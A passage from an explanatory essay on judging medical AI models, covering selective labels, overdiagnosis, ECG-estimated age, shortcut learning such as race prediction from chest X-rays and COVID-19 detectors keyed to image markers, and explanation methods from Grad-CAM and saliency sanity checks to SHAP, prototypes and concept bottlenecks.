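The evidence supports all three explanations to some extent, but we don't yet know how much each contributes. Scheduled repeat scans for both flagged and cleared patients would help, because doctors would no longer choose whom to scan again. König and colleagues call for such a study.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The missing scans in Leipzig are a case of the *selective labels problem*, in which people's earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that only a released defendant can miss the trial or commit another crime, so jailing someone hides the outcome that a risk model is supposed to predict.

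Later events therefore provide evidence about who was right when the judge releases someone the model would have jailed, but not when the judge jails someone the model would have released. Even the visible outcomes are imperfect. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that courts record substitutes such as re-arrest, which also depends on where the police look. The same problem arises in decisions about which families to investigate for child abuse, whom to hire or lend to, and which patients to test, according to a survey of the field in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

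Judges may also see things that are missing from the model's data, such as a threat made in court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge jails the 40 who behave threateningly. Of the 60 released, 6 commit a crime. A model trained on the released defendants will put the risk at 10% for everyone with that record. But if half of the jailed defendants would have committed a crime, the true rate for the 100 is 26%. The data alone show only that the rate is between 6%, if none of the jailed would have offended, and 46%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out what can be learned in this situation. An exact answer requires assuming, roughly, that released and jailed defendants with the same record have the same risk.

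*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes one remedy, which is to fill the gaps with the experts' own decisions in cases that they decide consistently. This may well improve a model, but it can't settle a disagreement between the model and the experts, because it assumes that the experts are right whenever they are consistent.

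A better remedy uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, because the lenient judge released them. If they commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used comparisons of this kind in New York City and estimated that a model could cut crime by released defendants by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. The method cannot test the model on defendants whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail.

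*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) addresses the same problem in emergency departments, where doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. Untested patients have no test result, but they do have a later medical history. Many patients whom the paper's model rated as high-risk went untested and then had heart problems or died. Their doctors might still have had good reasons not to test them, for example that a patient was too frail for the treatment a positive test would lead to. So the researchers also compared shifts on which doctors tested more or fewer patients for reasons unrelated to who came in. High-risk patients who arrived on shifts with more testing did better afterwards, while low-risk patients gained nothing. This suggests that the doctors were testing the wrong people, which the deaths among untested patients could not have shown alone.

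Selective labels are a smaller problem in mammography than in bail decisions, because most women return for another screening two years later whether or not they were recalled. In the Norwegian false-alarm study, every woman had two further screenings. All three screenings could still have missed a slow-growing tumour, so "cancer-free" in that study means that nobody had found a cancer.

### When the outcome itself misleads

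Even when a later test confirms a model's finding, it may not show that the finding mattered. A biopsy can show that the model flagged a real tumour, but not that the tumour would ever have done harm. Treating a harmless, or overdiagnosed, cancer exposes patients to surgery or drugs for no benefit. If a model excelled at finding such cancers, biopsies would repeatedly confirm its findings even as it made patients worse off.

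Early marks are especially open to this doubt, because a slow-growing tumour is more likely to have left visible traces four years earlier. In the Norwegian cancer study, 8 of the 61 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. But the other 53 were invasive, and 10 of those were grade 3, the most aggressive-looking kind. Overdiagnosis could explain some of the early marks, but hardly most of them.

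Researchers can still estimate how many cancers are overdiagnosed. A trial might randomly assign 10,000 women to screening with a model and 10,000 to screening without it. After one round, doctors might have found 80 cancers with the model and 60 without it. If the model only finds cancers earlier, the other group's total should catch up as missed tumours grow and cause symptoms. If screening stops and a gap of eight remains many years later, about eight of the cancers found with the model were probably overdiagnosed. Fewer advanced cancers or deaths in the model's group would be better evidence for the model than the 20 extra diagnoses.

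Acting on a prediction can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a network flags 100 people, ten of whom would develop a weak heart without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent five of the ten cases. The records will show that the network was right about five people, although it was right about ten. If doctors instead scan flagged patients more often, they will find more weak hearts among them, and the network will look more accurate than it is. Neither distortion could have occurred in the Norwegian studies or in Leipzig, because the researchers applied the models to old records and nobody had acted on the results.

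Once a model is in use, the surest way around this problem is a randomized trial, which compares outcomes between patients whose doctors see the predictions and those whose doctors do not. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such trials of ECG networks. In American primary care, with 22,641 patients, the odds of a new diagnosis of weak heart function were 1.32 times as high when doctors saw the model's result. In a Taiwanese hospital, with 13,631 patients, the rate of new diagnoses was 1.5 times as high. Neither trial led to more ultrasound scans overall. In both, roughly half of the flagged patients had no further examination, so their doctors were in effect overruling or ignoring the model. The trials show that the predictions help doctors find weak hearts, but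 researchers have not yet shown that patients live longer or stay out of hospital as a result.

### Predicted age: an error that predicts death

Age is a good test of the idea because each patient's true age is known. Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, trained a network on ECGs from more than 1.5 million Brazilian patients to estimate each patient's age. Its estimates were often off by several years. But patients whose age it overestimated by more than eight years died at 1.79 times the rate of those whose age it estimated to within eight years. Patients whose age it underestimated by more than eight years died at 0.78 times the rate of that same comparison group. The pattern held in two other groups of Brazilian patients, and even among people whose ECGs looked normal.

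Arguably, the network had not made a mistake. An ECG shows the effects of ageing and illness on the heart, not the person's date of birth. If a man of 50 has the heart of a typical 60-year-old, then 60 is a sensible reading of his ECG, and his higher risk of death suggests that the extra ten years measure something real. Researchers often call the predicted age "biological age" and treat the gap between it and a person's actual age as a finding about the person.

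The network's answer of 60 is still wrong for the question it was trained on. The deaths support a different claim, that people whose ECGs look old for their age die sooner than others of the same age. Anyone allowed to restate a model's claim after seeing the outcome can defend almost any error, since most errors are related to something. The restated claim is credible only if it then passes a test on new people, as this one did in the two other groups. The same caution applies to the ECG flags for weak hearts. A network that classified a patient's heart as currently weak was wrong if the scan was truly normal, even if it had found a good warning of future weakness.

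The gap in years also has a statistical problem. When a model is unsure, its estimates drift towards the average. Suppose the average patient is 50, and the network's estimate rises by only nine months for each extra year of true age. It will then estimate that a typical 80-year-old is 72.5 and a typical 20-year-old is 27.5. The 20-year-old seems to have aged too fast and the 80-year-old seems to have aged slowly, though neither is unusual. Comparing people only with others of the same age removes this effect.

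Even if large gaps between estimated and actual age are associated with more deaths on average, part of any individual's gap is noise, because a loose electrode or a restless patient can add years to the estimate. A known illness may explain the rest. If heart disease makes an ECG look older and also kills people, a doctor may learn little from the gap that isn't already in the patient's notes.

A network that estimates age more accurately from an ECG could be worse at predicting death. If it found a feature of the ECG that tracked age exactly, there would be no gap between estimated and actual age, and so nothing to predict death from. The gap is informative only because the network's errors about age depend on health. A researcher who wants to predict deaths can train a network on deaths directly, and any mismatch between its predictions and the recorded deaths is then a real error.

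## Real signal or shortcut: what the model may be picking up

Later events can confirm a model's prediction without showing which feature of the input produced it. For example, the ECG networks that predicted weak hearts may have relied partly on signs of poor general health. A model can make accurate predictions from evidence that people don't use and still not detect what they think it detects.

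A real perception has to meet three conditions. The input must contain the information. The information must come from the target itself, such as a disease, rather than from how people select, photograph or treat patients. And it must still predict the target in other places and at other times. A *shortcut* predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the target.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) gives the example of models that have used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The drain is visible in the X-ray, and most patients who have one do have a collapsed lung, but a doctor inserted it after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on drains will miss the untreated patients, who most need to be diagnosed.

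A sepsis warning system made by Epic, a hospital software company, had a similar flaw. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. A model that relies on the doctor's suspicion adds little when the doctor is wrong. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Michigan Medicine tested the system, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and caught only 7% of those whose sepsis a clinician had missed.

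Many shortcuts arise from a *confounder*, a factor associated with both the input and the label. Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 340 patients at hospital A but only 12 at hospital B have pneumonia. A model that flags everyone at A and nobody at B catches 340 of the 352 cases (97%) and correctly clears 988 of the 1,648 patients without pneumonia (60%). Its AUROC is 0.78, even though it gives every patient at the same hospital the same prediction.

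### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. One type of network had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on new images from the collection it had learned from, and 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other collections. Networks also recognized race from chest CT scans (0.80 to 0.90 on other collections) and from mammograms (0.81).

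The researchers used patients' self-reported race and treated race as a social category, not a biological one, so it was unclear what in an X-ray could reveal it. They tested the obvious candidates by trying to predict race from each one without the image.

| Information used | AUROC for race | AUROC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
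| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 | Above 0.95 |

None of these candidates predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The networks also did well when a candidate could not help them much, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index and 0.94 on X-rays with no sign of disease. Average bone density differs between racial groups, but the score was still 0.94 to 0.96 after the team clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears. However, a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore have contributed more than the other tests suggest, though balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

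Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images to find out where the information was. When they filtered out fine detail, the score stayed high until the images were severely blurred. When they kept only fine detail, it also stayed high, even on images the team's radiologists could not recognize as X-rays. Performance was above chance at 4 × 4 pixels. Removing any one square of a 3 × 3 grid made little difference, and in most cases one square alone was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The team could not trace the ability to any body part or level of detail.

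The researchers argued that differences in how hospitals take X-rays were an unlikely explanation, because the networks worked on outside collections and when trained on images from a single hospital or type of machine. They added that in two of the collections, staff had imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

### How the images were made

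Later studies cast doubt on that presumption. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) gave a model only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays. It distinguished Black from White patients, or Black from all other patients, with an AUROC of up to 0.77. Shades of grey depend on exposure and processing as well as the patient's body, and they run through the whole image. This could explain why Gichoya and colleagues found no particular region that mattered.

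William Lotter reported in 2024 that the technical settings of an X-ray influence how networks recognize race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes these settings, such as the view (the direction in which the beam crosses the body), as major contributors. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them from the front with a portable machine, while other patients are often X-rayed from behind. If portable X-rays are more common in one racial group, the view carries information about race even though it is not a feature of the body.

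Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used an AI system to describe how X-rays that a network confidently classified as White differed from those it classified as Asian. Many of the differences involved medical devices, such as the position of an implanted tube's tip, which depends on hospital practice. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian group emphasized normal findings. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. The network was only about 75% accurate, far below the best race classifiers, and it may not have used the differences that the AI system described. That system also ranked the right difference first in only 47% of benchmark tests.

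Age and sex can also stand in for race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart and varied the proportion of men and women in each racial group. When the sexes were balanced, the AUROC for race was 0.57. The AUROC rose towards 0.84, the network's score for recognizing sex, as the training data came closer to having only men among White patients and only women among all others. A network trained on such data need not learn anything about race. Patients' other illnesses alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as most of the networks trained on a single ultrasound view at the same hospital.

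Confounding by age and sex explains less of the result for chest X-rays. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) changed the test set so that all the White patients were women and all the others were men. The AUROC for race fell from 0.93 to 0.87. A similar change to the age mix lowered it to 0.85. The network must have been using something besides age and sex, or its score would have fallen much further.

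Some of the remaining information may come from the body. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that networks could still predict race from MRI scans after the researchers removed the heart from the images. The networks responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artefacts, only the first of which is anatomy. We don't yet know how much of the near-perfect score on chest X-rays would remain if hospitals took and processed every X-ray the same way.

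A network whose internal values reveal a patient's race doesn't necessarily use race in its diagnoses. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A network trained to identify colour might compute two measurements that, combined differently, also identify shape. Someone could then recover shape from those measurements, although shape had no influence on the network's answers about colour. Researchers who find race in a diagnostic model's internal values therefore still have to show that it affects the diagnosis. When Glocker and colleagues corrected for differences in age, disease and other characteristics between racial groups, the gaps in the models' error rates between those groups shrank but did not disappear.

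### Pneumonia, COVID-19, beer and cancer mutations

When hospitals have very different rates of disease, a model can use the easy shortcut of recognizing the hospital to predict disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A network trained to recognize the hospital identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the images. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

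A pneumonia model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from the original hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model's score rose at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

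Early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger confounder. Developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negatives from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 images from the NIH. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

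DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the model was using the small letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, because their style differed between the sources of the images. When they swapped the letters between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. The models may also have used some real signs in the lungs, but the researchers attribute only a minority of the performance to them.

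A shortcut is easiest to recognize when the prediction is absurd. In a 2024 study led from Dartmouth Health, Brandon Hill and two colleagues trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The AUROCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Medical Independent, 2025). The networks may have picked up differences in X-ray equipment, and Healthcare in Europe reports that one could learn the year an X-ray was taken. A knee may also reveal a person's sex, age or weight, all of which could be related to drinking beer. A network that relied on these would be using real information about the person, but it would not be detecting beer drinking itself.

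Dartmouth Health says the images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same archive Pierson's team used to study knee pain. Her pain model could have exploited similar differences. But it outperformed the radiologists' grade at each recruitment site when that site was left out of training, so recognizing particular sites cannot explain its advantage.

Pathologists can recognize cancer in a tissue slide, but they need a laboratory test to identify the genetic mutation that drives it. Several published studies reported that neural networks could identify these mutations from the slides. Thomas Serre's group at Brown University tested this for KRAS, a gene whose mutations drive about 20% of lung cancers. According to the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes*, the group used a laser to cut out clusters of cells and had each one tested for the mutation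 in a laboratory. Their model was usually right when given a whole slide, but its predictions for the separate clusters were guesses, and often wrong.

On whole slides, the model relied on signs of inflammation, which is only weakly associated with the mutation and has many other causes. This is strong evidence that the model did not recognize mutated cells, though the evidence covers only one gene in one cancer. The same group had reported in 2021 that another network really could detect cell death faster and more accurately than people, so superhuman accuracy alone is not a reason to suspect a shortcut.

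### Patterns that people cannot see

In these cases people could recognize the shortcut once someone pointed it out. *Adversarial examples* raise the possibility that some useful patterns are barely visible to people. These are inputs altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that changing one pixel can be enough. Many researchers took such errors as a sign that networks had learned nothing sensible.

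Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In a task with two classes, a feature of an image is useful if it correlates with the correct class. It is *robust* if that correlation stays positive even when an opponent alters each image in the most damaging way allowed. A useful but *non-robust* feature helps classify ordinary images, but a tiny alteration can make it indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on many such features because training rewards accuracy, not resemblance to human vision.

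Their main experiment used small photos in ten classes, such as dogs and cats. The researchers altered a photo of a dog imperceptibly until a network called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this across the collection, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these photos alone and tested it on ordinary ones. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. In a harder version, all photos of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these photos still scored 44%. The imperceptible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photos of the labelled class.

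The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepted in 2020 that such patterns can be predictive, but argued that they may be either properties of cats that people fail to notice or artefacts of the way a network processes images. He compared artefacts to lens flare, which comes from light interacting with a camera. Flare is not an object in the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun is. Buckner argued that scientists would need a theory of a network's artefacts before deciding which patterns to trust.

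Other experiments support parts of both positions. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. They fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary photos. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. This suggests that the patterns' usefulness depends partly on how a network learns, as we would expect if they were artefacts.

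People may also be more sensitive to the patterns than researchers had assumed. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two subtly altered copies of a photo and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

For a disputed diagnosis, the most important limit of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is that the test photos came from the same collection as the training photos. A pattern could therefore predict "cat" because of how people took, chose or compressed the cat photos, just as the style of a letter predicted COVID-19. Accuracy on such a test cannot show whether the pattern is a property of cats or of the collection.

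### Tests for shortcuts

Researchers usually start with *external validation*, which tests the model on data from places or times not included in its training. A model that passes doesn't rely entirely on quirks of the original hospitals, but it may still use shortcuts that exist everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the X-ray view in new hospitals too. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the original and new hospitals, a model that uses it will pass. The networks that identified race also did well on outside data, although the X-ray view probably helped them.

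A model's failure at a new hospital is ambiguous too, because the hospital may have different equipment or define the disease differently. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal lungs. But the models still did poorly when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes shortcuts the better explanation.

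*Matching on confounders* means comparing patients who are alike in the suspected factors, such as age, sex or hospital. If a model still separates sick from healthy patients of the same age and sex at the same hospital, those factors cannot explain its success. But researchers can match only on recorded factors. Gichoya and colleagues compared patients of similar body-mass index, but those patients' X-rays could still differ in view or processing. Matching can also remove a real signal. If researchers match patients on a symptom that the disease causes, they may discard the difference the model should detect.

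*Masking or altering the suspected feature* while leaving the rest of the image alone tests whether the model uses it, as in the experiment with the swapped letters. If the answer changes greatly, and equally large changes elsewhere in the image have less effect, that is direct evidence that the model relies on the feature. Heat maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, can suggest what to alter. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a model that generates modified chest X-rays for such tests.

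Masking works less well when the feature has no clear location. Sutariya and Petersen hid everything outside the lungs and trained models to diagnose disease from what was left. On outside data, the AUROC for recovering race from the models' internal values fell from 0.62 to 0.57, but the AUROC for diagnosis also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. The masks may have removed useful context or added misleading edges. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the AUROC for race to 0.59 and left the AUROC for diagnosis almost unchanged.

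A model can also rely on an irrelevant feature inside the region where doctors look for the disease. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Théo Sourget and colleagues masked parts of images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in photos of the eye used to detect glaucoma. They warn that the glaucoma model may still use a shortcut within that region.

Researchers can also *predict the label from the suspected shortcut alone*. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. These models detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A score near 0.5 means that the suspected feature is nearly useless by itself, as body-mass index was for predicting race. The feature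 could still help in combination with others, and this method would miss any shortcut that nobody thought to test.

If a shortcut alone scores highly, the model could be using it but doesn't necessarily depend on it. In Zech and colleagues' combined data, the hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861. But the pneumonia model also scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. Knowing the hospital could not help within either group, so the model must have used something else in the X-rays. That could have been pneumonia or a sign of which department had taken the image, which the team found networks could also recognize.

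## Methods that give reasons alongside predictions

A test for shortcuts can check only features that someone already suspects. If a model gave a reason for each prediction, people could notice that it relied on a chest drain or a stray letter without having suspected this in advance. An *explanation* is anything offered as a reason for a prediction, such as a heat map, a list of features, similar past cases or a paragraph of text.

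Developers can apply a separate method to explain a trained model's predictions afterwards, or they can build the model so that it derives each prediction from the reason it gives. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, hospitals mostly rely on explanations added afterwards because many of the tools in use are black boxes, models too complicated for a person to follow.

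### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what drove the prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues tested responded strongly to the letters in the margin of an X-ray. A heat map that highlighted a letter would have been faithful but implausible. One that highlighted only the lungs would have been plausible but hidden the models' reliance on the letters, the kind of failure nobody can detect by looking at the map.

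Researchers measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a person's judgement. In the *pointing game*, a heat map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the lesion a radiologist has outlined. To measure faithfulness, researchers change the input and measure how the model's output changes. A *deletion test* removes the pixels the explanation ranks as most important and records how fast the model's score falls. If the score falls no faster than it does when random pixels are removed, the ranking contains little information about the model.

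The choice of replacement pixels affects the result. An image with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes this problem and the usual remedy, which is to fill the gaps with more natural values, such as estimates from neighbouring pixels.

Few medical studies have made such a check. The review for radiologists cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 offered explanations, and only one formally measured their quality.

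### Heat maps

The best-known heat-map method, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), was designed for networks that scan an image for patterns. The last scanning layer produces feature maps, coarse grids that show where each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM combines these maps into a heat map.

1. Choose a class, such as "cancer", and take the network's score y for it.
2. For each feature map A, calculate how much y would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. The average over all cells is that map's weight, α.
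3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative values with zero.
4. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, with Z cells per map and k numbering the maps:

αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ (summed over the cells)

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ) (summed over the maps)

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each. The first contains 4, 1, 0 and 0, with a weight of 0.5, and the second contains 0, 3, 0 and 2, with a weight of −0.5. The weighted sums are 2, −1, 0 and −1, so the final map highlights only the first cell, which has the only positive sum. For a photo of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map that highlighted the cat when they chose the class "tiger cat" and the dog when they chose "boxer".

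Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the score drops, or trace the score back to individual pixels. Many of the resulting maps look convincing, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that do not depend on how a map looks. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until no trained weights remained. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

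Grad-CAM and the simplest pixel method passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that draws crisp outlines, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed as the network's weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. A doctor could have seen a neatly outlined tumour on a map that contained no information about why the network predicted cancer.

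A failure in these tests can also come from the images. If a photo contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test in which each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. In this version, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one. The original failure therefore proves that a sharp, sensible-looking map can be uninformative, but not that the method is useless.

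Some newer methods have the same weakness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reports that maps from two Grad-CAM variants, Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, still had correlations of 1.00 and 0.92 with the original maps after the network could no longer classify anything. Passing the randomization tests is not enough. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on networks that inspect manufactured parts. Grad-CAM scored 0.49 and 0.54 on two networks, where random orderings of the pixels scored 0.50 and 0.51. A different method, on a different type of network, scored 0.22, compared with 0.48 for random ordering.

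*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps from models that handle both images and text, partly by covering each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn. Each of these models failed at least one of three tests, while networks trained only to classify chest X-rays passed all three.

A mammography study shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and examined the saliency maps for 1,345 images that contained a cancer. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of images of fattier breasts and 44% of images of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Differences in the lesions, such as more calcifications in dense breasts, explained roughly half of that gap. Yet in at least 94% of images, removing the pixels that a map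 ranked highest lowered the network's score more than removing those it ranked lowest. The maps therefore contained information about the network, even though many missed the cancer. Some of the maps that missed may have accurately shown what the networks used, because the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts.

The opposite mistake is to treat the fact that an explanation highlights the tumour as proof that it reflects how the network made its prediction. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against this. In the well-known collection of MRI scans used in the study, a network can classify tumours from parts of the image outside the tumour.

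### Feature attribution

Heat maps assign importance to areas of an image. For a model that reads a patient's record, Shapley values show how much each entry contributed to the prediction. They come from cooperative game theory and divide the prediction among the entries as a prize would be divided among players. Software usually calculates them with a version of a method called SHAP.

Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of a stroke at 10%. If it knows only that this patient is 80, it predicts 20%. If it knows only the patient's high blood pressure, it predicts 14%, and if it knows both, 40%. The contribution of age depends on the order in which the model learns the facts. It adds 10 points if age comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 26 points if age comes second (from 14% to 40%). The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

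age = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 14) = 18 points

blood pressure = ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 20) = 12 points

The two values add up to 30 points, exactly the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The same method applies with more features, but 20 features can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, so software usually has to estimate the average across orders.

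The phrase "if it knows only" is the weak point, because most models need a value for every feature. The software therefore fills in the missing values, often from other patients, and may then run the model on an impossible patient, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note that people can exploit such inputs to manipulate SHAP's results, and repeat the advice to leave these inputs out of the calculation.

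Cinà and colleagues also point out that attribution suits some data better than others. A doctor who learns that a prediction depended on body-mass index and blood glucose can consider whether that makes sense, but a single pixel means nothing by itself. Even if a method highlights the kidney in a scan, the doctor doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney's shape, its brightness or something else in the same place.

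Different methods can also give different explanations for the same prediction. One might highlight a lung mass and another the edge of the image. The review for radiologists warns against choosing the explanation that matches medical expectations, because its plausibility is not evidence that it is more faithful to the model.

### Similar cases and prototypes

A model can also justify a prediction by showing similar earlier cases. In the simplest version, the network converts each image into a list of numbers, and a program finds the past images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. If the new image becomes (2, 5) and two past images are (2, 4) and (7, 1), their distances are 1 and about 6.4, so the program shows the first, along with that patient's diagnosis. The search happens after the prediction, so the cases it finds may not have influenced that prediction.

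Prototype networks build the comparison into the prediction. During training, the network learns a small set of typical image parts for each class. It then scores a new image by its similarity to them:

class score = Σ (weight of prototype × similarity to prototype)

If part of a mammogram has a similarity of 0.9 to a malignant prototype with a weight of 2, and 0.3 to a benign prototype with a weight of −1, the score for "malignant" is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. The explanation is that this part of the image resembles the malignant prototype, and the model did use that resemblance to calculate the score.

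The network measures resemblance by its own numbers. A radiologist may see that both image parts have spiky edges, when the network matched them on brightness. The explanation accurately shows which prototype counted toward the prediction, but not why the network scored the two parts as similar.

### Selecting the words that count

For text, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed *rationale extraction* in 2016. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks some of the words. Another, the predictor, sees only those words and makes the prediction. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

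prediction error + λ × number of words selected

where λ sets the price of each word. (The original version also had a penalty for choosing scattered words.) Take the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", from a review whose label is positive, and let λ be 0.02. If the selector keeps all eight words and the prediction error is 0.05, the total is 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21. If it keeps only "acting is superb" and the error rises to 0.08, the total is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, so training favours the short rationale.

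The predictor receives only the selected words, but this does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the selector processes the whole review. The selector could learn to pick "the" from negative reviews and "but" from positive ones, and the predictor could learn this code. The displayed words would then determine the prediction without being the reason for it, since the selector would already have classified the review.

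### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) requires a network to describe an image in named features, or concepts, before making a prediction.

 One part of the network, g, turns the image x into scores for the concepts, and another part, f, makes the prediction from those scores alone:

prediction = f(g(x))

Developers need training images that experts have labelled with the concepts as well as the answer. They can train the two parts separately or train them together to reduce

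error in the prediction + λ × error in the concepts

where a larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right.

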